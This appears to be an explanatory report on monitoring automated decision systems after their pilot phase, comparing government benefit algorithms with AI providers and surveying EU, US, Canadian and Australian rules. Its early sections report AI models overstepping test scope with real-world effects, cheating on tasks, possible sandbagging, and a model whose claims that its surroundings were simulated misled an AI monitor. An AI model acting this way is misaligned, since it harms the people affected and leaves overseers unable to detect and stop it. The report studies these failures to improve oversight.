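These incidents reverse the usual expectation that supervision is closest during a pilot. They occurred in tests that Anthropic regularly ran before releasing a model. To measure what the models could do, testers had turned off the safeguards that customers' versions have, so the models had less automatic protection than released ones. The testers had not replaced those safeguards with adequate monitoring.

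The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident in August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This incident did not involve the misconfiguration that Anthropic had first blamed for its own incidents.

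### Whether AI monitors can replace people

The main argument for using AI models as monitors is the amount of material people would otherwise have to review. Claude reviewed 9.2 million records. At five minutes per record, the same work would have taken more than 400 people a year. Five minutes would also have been too short for the runs behind the four incidents, which each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

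When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it used an AI model to monitor the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote while working. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the monitor found many cases of cheating on tasks and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose.

People sometimes overrule a monitor that is right. Anthropic uses automated checks to find faults, such as rewarding cheating, in the practice tasks it trains its models on. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The paid testers of Claude Code described earlier also approved most of the dangerous commands that an automated check would have blocked.

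Anthropic tested several automated monitors on the incidents after the fact, with mixed results.

| Monitor | How it works | Result on the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| New live monitor | Blocks an action before it takes effect | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model | Block prohibited cyber activity | Would have blocked the three main incidents |
| Classifiers in Claude Code's automatic mode | Block dangerous actions by agents | Would have blocked two of the three |
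| New offline monitors | Review a model's written reasoning afterwards | Missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others |

The last result is the strongest evidence against relying on AI monitors alone. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this and wrongly concluded that there was no real harm. The successes in the table are also less impressive than they look, because Anthropic built some of these monitors after the incidents, knowing what they had to catch. A fairer test would use incidents the designers had never seen.

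An AI monitor can repeat the same mistake across millions of records, whereas two people reading the same file will often make different mistakes. This risk may be greater when the monitor and the model it checks are from the same family, if both tend to misread a situation in the same way. In its own assessment, Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to classify what other models had written. Staff designed these classifiers and read some of the flagged text but could not check every result.

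Automation may also move the shortage of people to a later stage. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and a person still had to decide what to do with each flagged task. The company stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month to rebuild the process, and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. Rao and colleagues had identified this staffing barrier, and it arose here even though machines did the first reading.

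On this evidence, AI monitors can take over most of the log reading, but people are still needed to find out how much the monitors miss. They could read a random sample of what the monitor has passed, or plant known problems in the logs and count how many it flags. Someone also needs the authority to stop a model. Anthropic's new live monitor divides the work roughly this way. It blocks the action and ends the task by itself, then alerts a person.

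### Comparison with the public systems

AI providers and public agencies both focus on the decision to launch and then face a much larger volume of cases. Both have also started looking for a fault only after outsiders drew attention to one. Journalists and benefit recipients did this for Robodebt, and a competitor's disclosure did it for Anthropic. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the first day of its review, while the Australian government kept averaging incomes for almost three years after the press coverage of January 2017, perhaps partly because pausing tests cost Anthropic far less than ending Robodebt would have cost a government that had already budgeted for the savings.

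A provider that runs its own model has a clear advantage in its records. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of test records for a problem it had not known about when it saved them, whereas the Dutch benefits agency could not reconstruct its model's selections. Customers' conversations are harder to search this way, for the privacy reasons already described.

A provider also serves many deployers at once, so a fault or a repair can reach thousands of organisations on the same day. Responsibility is harder to assign than in a single agency. If a model used by 50 benefits agencies starts to misread one kind of payslip, the provider sees ordinary-looking requests and each agency sees a few odd decisions. Someone would have to combine the agencies' outcomes with the provider's logs to discover that the odd decisions had the same cause.

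Models also change much faster than the public systems did. Robodebt used averaging for more than four years. Anthropic reported on the risks of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by September it was testing Opus 5 for the faults found in the models between them. Each replacement is tested again, so models are reviewed more often than a system at an agency with no further decision date. But evidence about the old model becomes much less useful, and an agency that carefully piloted one version may soon be using another.

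Automated monitoring can grow with use without a matching increase in staff. An agency that doubles its caseload needs twice as many officers to check the same share of cases, while an AI provider can run a classifier on every request if it pays for the computing. The OpenAI estimate shows that a company may still leave a sizeable part of its traffic unmonitored.

An AI model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, whereas Robodebt's software calculated the same debt whether or not anyone was evaluating it. This difference weakens a comparison with pilots more than any other. METR (2026), in its March review of an earlier Anthropic report, raised the concern that models' awareness of being tested weakens assessments of their alignment. Anthropic's August report lists this awareness among its own limitations.

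Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. On a real network, they might have stopped, or they might have made the same mistake as Mythos 5. More runs of the same simulation would not show which, so Anthropic would need evidence from real use, with a monitor able to stop the model in time.

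## Legal duties to monitor, and what audits find in practice

Human Services, the Dutch benefits agency and Anthropic each decided which checks to run on their own systems and when to look at the results. Governments have begun to require some of this monitoring. As of December 2026, though, the monitoring duties in the most detailed law, the European Union's AI Act, do not yet apply to benefits software, and under the American rules federal agencies mostly oversee their own compliance.

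### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act reserves its main duties for high-risk systems, which include software that helps decide who receives a public benefit. The amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), divides monitoring between the provider and the deployer. Under Article 72, the provider must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. Under Article 26, the deployer must monitor the system in operation, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

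Suppose a benefits agency buys a risk model, and an analyst finds that it selects recent immigrants far more often than other claimants who make just as many errors. If the agency has reason to think that the model endangers people's fundamental rights even when officers use it as instructed, it must suspend the model and promptly tell the provider and the national regulator. The Dutch benefits agency could have run such an analysis every year, but it had no comparable rule for what to do with the result.

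The duty to suspend helps only if the monitoring can reveal the problem. Deployers monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. If the instructions recommend tracking the hit rate, an agency could follow them and never learn which errors the model misses or whom it selects. Public bodies must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it, but they have to update it only if they consider that something has changed.

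Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the regulator, normally within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of them. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights also counts as a serious incident, so a benefits model could cause a reportable incident without physically harming anyone. The reporting period starts only when somebody notices the incident. If a fault began in January and came to light on 20 August, the provider would meet the 15-day deadline by reporting it by 4 September.

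The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with the timescales of the earlier cases. The Dutch risk model had last run more than two years before the finance ministry published its analysis of whom the model had selected. Other laws may require an agency to keep records for longer, but one that kept them only for the Act's minimum period could not have repeated that analysis.

Police forces have a partial exemption, because neither the deployer's duty to pass on information nor the provider's monitoring covers their sensitive operational data. A company that sells crime forecasts may therefore learn less about how its product performs than a company that sells software to hospitals.

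### Dates, and the treatment of pilots

The EU originally meant most high-risk duties to start in August 2026. It postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists a grace period for the monitoring requirement as well. The new duties that began on 2 December 2026 concern banned practices and synthetic content, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

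Systems already in use may have longer to comply. Under the timetable that applied in 2024, public authorities had until August 2030 to make their existing high-risk systems compliant, according to *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024), a report by the Netherlands Court of Audit.

Supporters of the delay argue that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they could comply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, replies that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels only gained more time. She objects that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict. Someone who thinks they are too lax could make the same criticism of the delay, because it gave agencies another 16 months in which the Act does not require them to monitor such systems.

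The Omnibus also softened a monitoring rule. The Act had required the European Commission to issue a binding template for providers' monitoring plans by February 2026. The Commission must now publish guidance instead, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Providers of stand-alone systems will then have three months to adapt their plans to the guidance, or longer if the Commission publishes it early.

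The Act applies to pilots on real people, because its exemption for research and testing before a product's release does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The version the EU passed in 2024 limited such tests of high-risk systems to six months, extendable once by another six, and generally required informed consent. Providers must register the tests, but only regulators and the Commission can see the entries unless the provider agrees to publication. A claimant's lawyer searching the public database could therefore find a system in routine use but not the pilot that came before it.

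### US federal agencies

In the United States, OMB's Memorandum M-25-21 gave federal agencies a year from April 2025 to put minimum safeguards in place for high-impact AI. Agencies must now safely stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. The memorandum presumes that crime forecasts, fraud detection in government services and decisions on benefit penalties are high-impact, though an official can argue in writing that a particular system is not.

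The monitoring requirement is sensible but loose. Agencies must test their systems and have people review them periodically "where feasible", in a way that can detect changes in the software, the data or the setting. This amounts to a check for drift, but the memorandum sets no frequency or sample size, so an agency that reads ten files a year could say that it complies.

Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must personally certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. However, the officer who decides whether to waive a safeguard is also responsible for promoting AI adoption within the agency.

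OMB exempts pilots "of limited scale and duration" from the safeguards but does not define either limit. Agencies must track pilots centrally, but the publication requirement covers only waivers and decisions that a system is not high-impact. An agency could therefore keep extending a pilot without telling the public, though this gap in the rules is not evidence that any agency has done so. Some agencies have planned for the transition out of the pilot phase. The Federal Reserve Board's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), for example, includes "structured pathways from AI pilot to production".

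The definition of AI leaves a larger gap, because M-25-21 excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Dutch risk model would count as AI, because it learned its weights from past claims and M-25-21 sets no minimum level of complexity. Robodebt's averaging would probably not count, because dividing a year's income by 26 involves no learning. The Netherlands Court of Audit reads the European definition similarly, and gives a decision tree that applies benefits law as an example of an algorithm that is not AI.

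### Canada and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since 2019, avoids this problem by covering any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a person or business, however simple the software. Before putting a system into production, a department must complete and publish an impact assessment that assigns it one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The department must monitor outcomes on a schedule, and review the assessment regularly and whenever the system's function or scope changes.

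The directive makes the senior official in charge of the program responsible for these steps. It excludes systems in test environments. A trial on old files would be exempt, but a pilot that decides real claims is hard to describe as a test environment, so the exclusion is probably narrower than the American one.

Compliance is harder to establish. In 2024 the Canadian Press reported that Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University, had counted about 300 uses of automated tools in the federal government, while departments had published fewer than 20 impact assessments. Many of those tools don't make decisions about anyone and need no assessment, so the gap overstates the number of breaches. Someone would have to check each tool to find the true number.

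The Royal Commission found that legal doubts had been hidden and tribunal defeats had gone unpublished. Australia responded partly by replacing the old tribunal in October 2024 with the Administrative Review Tribunal, which must publish decisions that reach a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for government policy.

The Royal Commission also recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body with the power to monitor and audit them. The government accepted, or accepted in principle, all of the Commission's recommendations in November 2023, and consulted the public on the framework a year later. Its AI policy, revised in December 2025, requires agencies to keep an internal register of certain uses and name someone accountable for each. The general framework matters more because the AI policy may not cover another scheme built on simple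 arithmetic.

| | EU AI Act | US memorandum M-25-21 | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must monitor | Provider and deployer | The agency that uses the system | The department that uses the system |
| What triggers action | Reason to suspect a risk, or a serious incident | A missing safeguard, or signs of harm | A scheduled review, or a change in function or scope |
| Who can stop the system | The deployer, which must suspend it, and the regulator | The agency, which must stop a system that does not comply | The department |
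| Pilots on real cases | Special rules for real-world tests | Exempt under four conditions | Covered, unless in a test environment |
| In force | High-risk duties from December 2027 | Safeguards due since April 2026 | Since 2019 |

### Frontier models

A regulator can list benefits software as high-risk because it has one main use. The most capable general models have thousands of uses, so lawmakers have put duties on their developers instead. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report that includes their assessment of catastrophic risks.

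That report is due at release, but other duties continue. A developer must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter limit of 72 hours for reporting incidents. In the EU, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to track and report serious incidents since August 2025.

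The US federal scheme mostly covers the period before release. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before launch. That access ends at launch, but the government has stopped released models by other means. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In an October 2026 analysis, Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Information reported in November that the administration would not release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what officials test for or what results would make them object.

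Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), with a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The resident evaluators come closest to continuing monitoring because they could watch a model in use month to month, whereas METR's review of Anthropic's risk report relied on what the company had written.

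David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The objection has some force, because a company with thousands of employees can host evaluators far more easily than a new competitor. It is weaker against duties that apply only to the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to train. Other critics doubt that short delays achieve much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's own decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

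### What Dutch auditors counted

The Netherlands has some of the best figures on what government bodies do in practice, partly because the childcare benefits scandal made parliament ask for them. In 2024 the Court of Audit asked 70 organisations to list every AI system they were using or had tried in the past five years. They reported 433 systems, of which 167 were ongoing experiments, 141 had ended and 120 were in use. The status of the other five was unknown.

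DutchNews (2024) reported that around half of the systems had not been properly assessed for dangers. Organisations said they had made no risk assessment for 28% of the systems, and for another 26% it was unknown whether anyone had, leaving 54% without a demonstrable assessment. Organisations expected 30 of their systems to count as high-risk under the AI Act, and about a third of these had no assessment.

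Only 22 of the 433 systems, or 5%, were in the public register of algorithms. But the total includes experiments and abandoned systems, and not every system has to be registered. Still, even if all 22 registered systems had been in use, more than four-fifths of the systems in use would have been missing from the register.

The English summary of the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that for 35% of the AI systems in use, the organisations did not know whether the system was meeting expectations, in some cases because they had never set a goal. Without a goal, an agency has nothing to compare its measurements with. The organisations said that 82 of the 141 discontinued systems had performed as well as expected or better. Some ended because nobody had the capacity to develop them further, so a pilot that was never rolled out did not necessarily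 fail its test.

The organisations reported all of these numbers themselves, and the Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) did not check whether they were correct or complete. It noted that organisations have an incentive to avoid the high-risk label, because the label brings stricter duties. In a presentation of the results, van Noordt (2024) quoted an organisation that expected to reclassify some of its systems once it did the classification properly. The count also left out military systems, civil servants' personal use of AI, and software that only follows fixed rules. Because the count covered only one point in time, it cannot show whether the missing assessments had lapsed after a pilot or had never existed.

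The register had grown to 1,000 algorithms by September 2025, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter in which the interior ministry considered making registration a legal duty. This number can't be compared with the previous year's 22, because the register includes algorithms that are not AI. A month earlier, the cabinet had accepted that progress on registration was still insufficient, as Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op Rapportage AI- en Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025) reports.

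Two studies from October 2026 looked at the quality of the entries and of the guidance behind them. The central government's audit service examined 37 entries from ten organisations, and Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarises the results. Staff had almost always filled in the administrative fields correctly, but the field for impact assessments was empty in two-thirds of the entries. The field for weighing pros and cons listed almost only pros, and an outsider could not follow a third of the entries at all. Five of the ten organisations had no process for registering algorithms they had bought from a supplier.

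The second study asked eight organisations, including the tax authority, about the government's guidance on managing algorithms. Six had barely known it existed. Three could largely show that their algorithm complied with data protection law, and only two algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose. The samples are small, and an empty field doesn't prove that nobody did an assessment. But the auditors looked at actual entries and asked for evidence, so their findings are more reliable than the 2024 questionnaire on the points they cover.

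Auditors can also know a system well and still be unsure of its effect. In *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026), the Court asked for improvements to the algorithm that Dutch customs uses to choose which exports to check, and found it hard to establish how far the checks prevent the misuse of goods abroad. Customs officers can count the shipments they stop but can rarely find out what happened to those they let through, so the problem of selective labels arises here too.

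### American inventories and a survey of hospitals

US agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. The first release of the 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 uses, of which agencies had marked 227 as affecting people's rights or safety. Agencies compiled it under the Biden administration's memorandum M-24-10. The Federation of American Scientists notes that this memorandum already required risk assessments and a clear process for waivers. Agencies received extra time to comply with the safeguards for many of the 227 uses.

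The public can learn from an inventory that a system exists, which Robodebt's recipients often had to work out from a debt notice. But an inventory is a poor measure of monitoring, because each agency decides what to list and how to label it. The Defense Department does not have to list individual uses, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the safeguards. A low number of waivers could mean that agencies comply, or that they have classified difficult cases as not high-impact. An auditor could tell which by reclassifying a random sample of the uses that agencies consider low-impact.

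Outside central government, about 65% of the 2,425 US hospitals that answered a 2023 survey used predictive models, for example to identify patients whose condition might suddenly worsen (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025, *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*). Of those using them, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on data from their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias in the same way.

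Local checks matter because a model can do much worse in one hospital than its developer's tests suggest. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the University of Michigan's hospital. Given a randomly chosen patient with sepsis and another without, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time. The developer had reported 76% to 83%, and guessing would achieve 50%. At the score threshold they studied, the model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

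The hospital survey relied on self-reports. A hospital that tested a model once before installing it could give the same answer as one that tests it every month, so the 61% figure is an upper limit on the share that keeps monitoring accuracy locally. The data are also from 2023, before many hospitals adopted tools based on large language models, whose free-text answers are harder to score.

### The British housing-benefit figures

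Britain has an unusually direct comparison between a pilot and routine use. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag housing-benefit claims that may be wrong, which local councils then review. In June 2024 *The Guardian* reported on internal figures obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. In the pilot, 64% of the claims the model rated high-risk were wrong. Over three years of routine use, only about a third were wrong, and about 200,000 people had correct claims reviewed.

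A manager who trusted the pilot would expect every 1,000 reviews to produce 640 corrections and 360 wasted checks. At the live rate, they would produce about 350 corrections and 650 wasted checks. The burden on honest claimants and the cost of finding each error would both be almost twice the forecast.

The gap between the two reported rates doesn't establish that the model deteriorated. Drift is a plausible cause, because routine use began during the pandemic, when many people's incomes changed suddenly. But pilot staff may also have searched each file more thoroughly than busy councils did, or the two figures may count different kinds of correction. The rate among flagged claims isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. If councils had also reviewed a random sample of unflagged claims, the DWP would know whether the model still found errors much more often than chance. A hit rate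 of one in three would be far better than chance if one claim in 20 were wrong, but only slightly better if one in four were.

Somebody also kept recording the results of the reviews after the pilot, which allowed campaigners to compare them with the forecast. But the department seems not to have set a threshold in advance at which it would have to explain the shortfall or suspend the model.

Bias received less attention at first. In 2023 the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reported that the DWP had only a limited ability to test whether its fraud models treated some groups unfairly. Claimants did not always answer the optional questions about their background, and the department kept the answers in separate computer systems. The DWP later analysed a different model, which looks for fraud in requests for advance payments, and found significant disparities related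 to age, disability, marital status and nationality. The analysis did not cover race, sex or religion. Pressure from the auditors was probably one reason for the analysis, although journalists and campaigners were also asking for it.

### Permission that expires

Because the rules leave so much to the organisations they govern, several designs try to ensure that approvals are reviewed later. The simplest is to let a permission lapse unless an official renews it. M-25-21 applies this to waivers but not to the systems. A stricter version would switch off a benefits model every two years unless the agency produced new results from a random sample.

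The drawback is a full review at every deadline, even for systems that work well. American states learned this with sunset laws, which close a public agency on a set date unless legislators renew it. By the early 1980s, 36 states had adopted such laws, but about a third later repealed or suspended them, largely because the reviews took so much time and led to few closures. The main objection is therefore that renewal becomes a formality, though requiring new evidence for a renewal reduces that risk. An agency can also become so dependent on a system that nobody dares to let it lapse. It could reduce this risk by keeping enough trained officers to manage without the software for a few weeks.

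### A standing random sample

American unemployment insurance has had a permanent programme of random audits since the 1980s. Most states investigate 480 paid claims and 450 denied claims a year. Auditing denied claims reveals people who were wrongly refused money, whom an agency looking only for overpayments would never find. If each investigation takes a full working day, a state needs about four investigators, however many claims it handles.

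The sample has worked well enough for measuring wrong payments but much less well for reducing them. The estimated share of wrong payments has been above 10% in most of the past ten years. Investigators can report the rate, but state officials have to fix the causes.

Attaching penalties to the results can make the measurement unreliable. The US food-assistance programme also uses random samples, and it fines states with high error rates and once paid bonuses to those with low ones. Some states manipulated their reviews to hide errors. The federal government did not publish national error rates for 2015 and 2016 because it could not trust the data. In 2017, Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about US$7 million to settle claims over the practice. An agency with a standing sample should have outsiders recheck some of the files, particularly if managers' budgets depend on the result.

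### A new evaluation after set changes

Calendar deadlines can come too late for software that changes every few months. M-25-21 requires agencies to plan for a new assessment after any significant modification, which it defines as an update or a change of context that makes earlier evaluations misleading. The definition covers using an unchanged model on a new group of people. Under such a rule, Chicago's police would have had to evaluate versions 2 to 5 of their list instead of relying on a study of version 1.

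This takes a lot of staff time when updates are frequent. If a provider changes a model six times a year and the agency checks 390 cases each time, at two hours per case, the work takes 4,680 hours, or nearly three full-time officers. The agency will be tempted to call each update minor. A series of small updates can also add up to a large change without any of them triggering a review, and drift can badly degrade a model that nobody has changed. A fixed set of test cases helps with updates, because the agency can quickly run every version on it and order a full evaluation when the results differ by more than an agreed amount.

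Analysts at the Dutch benefits agency recognised the risk model's decline by running an older version on current claims, which is some evidence that such comparisons work.

### An outside monitor with its own money

The Dutch tax authority, which ran the benefits agency while the risk model was in use, is under a five-year period of supervision announced in 2024. Over several years, a supervisor can see whether promised repairs are made and whether they last, which an auditor cannot see in a single visit. But if the supervision works, it will look unnecessary by the time it ends in about 2029, and the tax authority will then have to decide whether checking should continue, as an agency does at the end of a pilot.

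The usual weakness in monitoring is a lack of money. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, has urged the government to fund more supervisory capacity and maintain its attention to the responsible use of algorithms. It finds that smaller public bodies lag behind because they have few staff available for controls. Another problem arises when a monitor depends on the agency it supervises for its budget, as NASA's safety staff did.

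The best evidence that outside audits change behaviour comes from village road projects in Indonesia, not from AI. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) randomly chose some of about 600 villages and told them that government auditors would certainly examine their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. Missing spending fell by about eight percentage points. Encouraging villagers to attend meetings about the project had little effect on average. The experiment concerned theft, which people can stop as soon as they expect to be caught. An agency that doesn't know its model is wrong can't fix it just because it expects an audit, though it might be more willing to look for errors.

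### A named person who can stop the system

Someone has to act on what these checks find. The AI Act requires deployers to give oversight to people with authority. One organisation in the Dutch audit service's study assigns responsibility for each algorithm separately rather than for the whole organisation. According to Gemeente.nu, this takes more work but brings control closer to the people who run the system. But in the Robodebt case, a manager close to daily operations said she had proposed declaring a major incident and been overruled.

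A person with the formal power to stop a system may not use it if doing so would end their career. Stopping a system also causes immediate, visible problems, whereas the harm from letting it run may stay hidden for years. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that when the Social Insurance Bank, which administers Dutch personal care budgets, stopped using an algorithm for assessing applications, civil servants had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

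No controlled study in this field has compared agencies that have such a person with agencies that do not, so the evidence consists of individual cases. They suggest that the power to stop a system is easier to use when the stop is temporary and causes little disruption. An agency could prepare for a stop by deciding who will handle the cases, which payments will continue, and what result from the random sample will allow the system to restart.
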